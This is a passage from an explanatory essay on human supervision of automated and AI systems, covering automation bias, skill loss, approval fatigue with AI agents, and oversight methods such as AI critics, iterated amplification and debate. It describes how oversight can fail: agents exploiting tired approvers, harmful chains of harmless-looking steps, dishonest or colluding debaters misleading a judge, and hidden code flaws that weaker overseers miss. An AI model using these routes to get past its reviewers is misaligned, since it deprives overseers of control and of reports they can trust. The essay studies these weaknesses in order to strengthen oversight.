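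The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They were paying attention but expected the car to deal with it. Some may have assumed that nobody would let them crash on a test track, so the share who would crash on a public road could be lower. But the result is strong evidence that a camera watching the driver's eyes cannot detect misplaced trust.

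Automation bias produces the same kind of error when a machine gives advice. For example, drivers have followed their satellite navigation into rivers. People may have no reason to doubt a system that has always been right, so the bias is easiest to recognise when evidence against its advice is in plain sight.

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement without scrutinising it. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. They could ask an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles wrongly. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Rewards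 and feedback did not remove the pattern.

On those figures, surrender would still raise a person's average score if the assistant were right more than 37.5 per cent of the time (15 divided by 40). Following a good assistant may be sensible for someone who just wants correct answers. A supervisor has a different job, because the organisation already has the machine's answers and employs the supervisor to find the wrong ones. A supervisor who copies every answer corrects none of the machine's errors, even if the joint score is high.

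### How skill fades, or never develops

The most discussed evidence that working with AI can weaken expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

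A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and unlikely to be chance alone. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per doctor. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly because they had got used to the machine highlighting things for them. Hospitals could test this by checking whether detection recovers after a few weeks without AI, since a change of habit should reverse faster than a loss of skill.

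Beginners can fail to acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group also did worse at debugging, which is a skill people need to review an AI's code. Trifonov and Levit point out that developers who engaged more actively with the assistant tended to learn more, though this analysis was exploratory and more motivated people may have chosen to work that way. The experiment covered one short task, so it does not show how much these developers would know after a year on the job.

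### Agents that outrun their overseers

An AI agent can act faster than anyone can check it. If it takes an action every two seconds and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the person would need five hours to review an hour of the agent's work. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Competition makes that loss of efficiency hard to accept.

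*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging each step, foreseeing side effects and granting permission. Because agents keep interrupting to ask for approval, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading the requests closely. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

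Agents are also hard to supervise because people usually delegate a job so they can do something else meanwhile. The National Academies note that automation encourages people to attend to other tasks, which makes them less likely to be watching when something goes wrong. A person who returns to an agent after twenty minutes has to reconstruct what it did, much like the captain returning to the cockpit.

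Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training will reward smooth writing even when the plan is bad, and the next version will be harder to supervise. The mechanism is plausible, but their position paper contains no new experiments and does not measure whether this has happened.

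They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some of their evidence for decline is users' own reports of boredom and difficulty concentrating, which are better evidence of inattention than of permanently lost ability.

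### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy for misplaced trust is to have the radiologist record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. The radiologist then has to look at the scan, and the hospital gets a record of the radiologist's unaided diagnosis.

In the experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These arrangements reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with displaying a recommendation and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the arrangements that worked best, which gives a company that wants satisfied users a reason not to adopt them.

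People who judge a case before seeing the machine's advice can become attached to their own first answer, as may have happened in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Judging first therefore suits a hospital whose staff accept too much of the machine's advice, but could do harm where staff already reject too much of it.

Making every decision before consulting the machine also takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made a system perform worse, because operators made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. The method suits a single diagnosis much better than an agent's work, because a programmer who decided in advance how to perform each of an agent's 300 steps would have done most of the job.

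### Practice without the machine

Practice addresses lost skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where this was impractical. The National Academies cite studies in which periods of manual work improved engagement and helped people retain their skills. Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

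The Air France crew shows why the kind of practice matters. Pilots who know that a simulator session is about stalls can prepare the correct response, so they practise recovering from a stall but not recognising one. BEA also noted that a familiar exercise cannot reproduce the shock of a real failure. A better session would include unexpected failures with confusing symptoms, at the altitude where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

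Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge proposed teaching operators general strategies and having them solve problems using what they know about the system. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a problem. Radiologists who practise on old scans face the same problem, because those scans contain mistakes that people already know about, while an updated model may make new ones.

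Practice does little to prevent the other two failures, inattention and overreliance on the machine. A pilot who flew by hand yesterday may still be inattentive today, and a skilled driver may still expect the car to brake by itself.

### Fewer but weightier checkpoints

Approval fatigue is a reason to ask people less often. A user who spends three seconds on each of an agent's 200 approval requests has spent ten minutes without examining anything properly. In the same time, the user could give two minutes each to five important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which the agent may act alone, grouping related actions for review, and letting software check whatever requires no judgement.

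Choosing the five decisions is difficult. Deleting a database is an obvious candidate, but an agent could also do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as copying a file, changing who may read it and moving it to a shared folder. Reviewing these steps as a group makes the pattern easier to see, but the review has to happen before the agent does anything irreversible. With fewer checkpoints, each lapse in review also does more harm.

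An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's work, and can give those who miss them a break or further training. The test needs a fair number of errors to be informative. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 has a measured detection rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers who know that some errors are tests have less reason to lose trust in the agent.

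Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring how long people spend on each review. If the time falls while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer may be paying less attention or may have become more efficient. They acknowledge that managers could use these records for surveillance, and that staff who know they are being timed may leave a request open to look thorough.

### Machine help for the supervisor

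All these remedies assume that a supervisor with enough attention, independence and practice could recognise the error. But a machine's work may eventually be too long or too difficult for any person to check unaided. Researchers have proposed giving the supervisor AI helpers, reasoning that a judge who cannot solve a problem may still settle a small question on which the solution depends.

An AI critic points out possible errors for a person to check. If a second program marks a faint spot that a radiologist would have overlooked, the radiologist can examine it. OpenAI researchers tested critics for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators preferred the critic's review to a human reviewer's in 63 per cent of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported errors that did not exist. People working with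 a critic caught about as many real errors as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

Iterated amplification breaks a large task into parts small enough for a person to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. The process runs as follows:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines their answers.
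3. Developers train the system to produce the combined answer by itself.
4. The person uses the improved system as a helper on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

The original tests used simple algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a related method on whole books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries were as good as human ones for only about 5 per cent of books. Splitting a task can lose whatever connects its parts, such as a minor remark in chapter 2 that explains the ending. Errors can also accumulate. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers and each is independently right 99 per cent of the time, all 100 will be right only 37 per cent of the time.

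In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) argues that each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one system defends a calculation of 1,024 steps. Its opponent asks for the result at the halfway point, says which half contains an error, and repeats this with that half. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge could settle far harder questions this way than by inspecting a single argument.

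Experiments support this most clearly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters could read and quote them. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without any help. AI judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. But anyone could have checked those answers by reading the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than listening to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters had no extra information, though, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

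A large difference in ability weakens the method further. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 points on the rating scale used for chess, where the stronger player would expect to score about 91 per cent, the overseer succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only 10 per cent when it had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code. The figures come from games between models and do not carry over directly to human supervisors, but they give no reason to expect that a helper can make up for a difference in ability, however large.

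Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. But a dishonest system might build an argument so complicated that its opponent detects an error without being able to find the faulty step. The method also fails if the two systems cooperate to mislead the judge, or if they learned the same mistake from the same data and neither raises it. Using systems from different developers reduces these risks, though their training data may still overlap.

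A critic has to be reliable too, or at least fail in ways the supervisor can detect. A critic that marks suspicious spots on a scan can compensate for a radiologist's inattention, but if it is nearly always right, the radiologist may stop looking anywhere it has not marked. Someone then has to watch for the critic's mistakes, as Bainbridge's operator had to watch for a broken alarm. A hospital could have radiologists examine some scans before turning the critic on, then compare their findings with the critic's.
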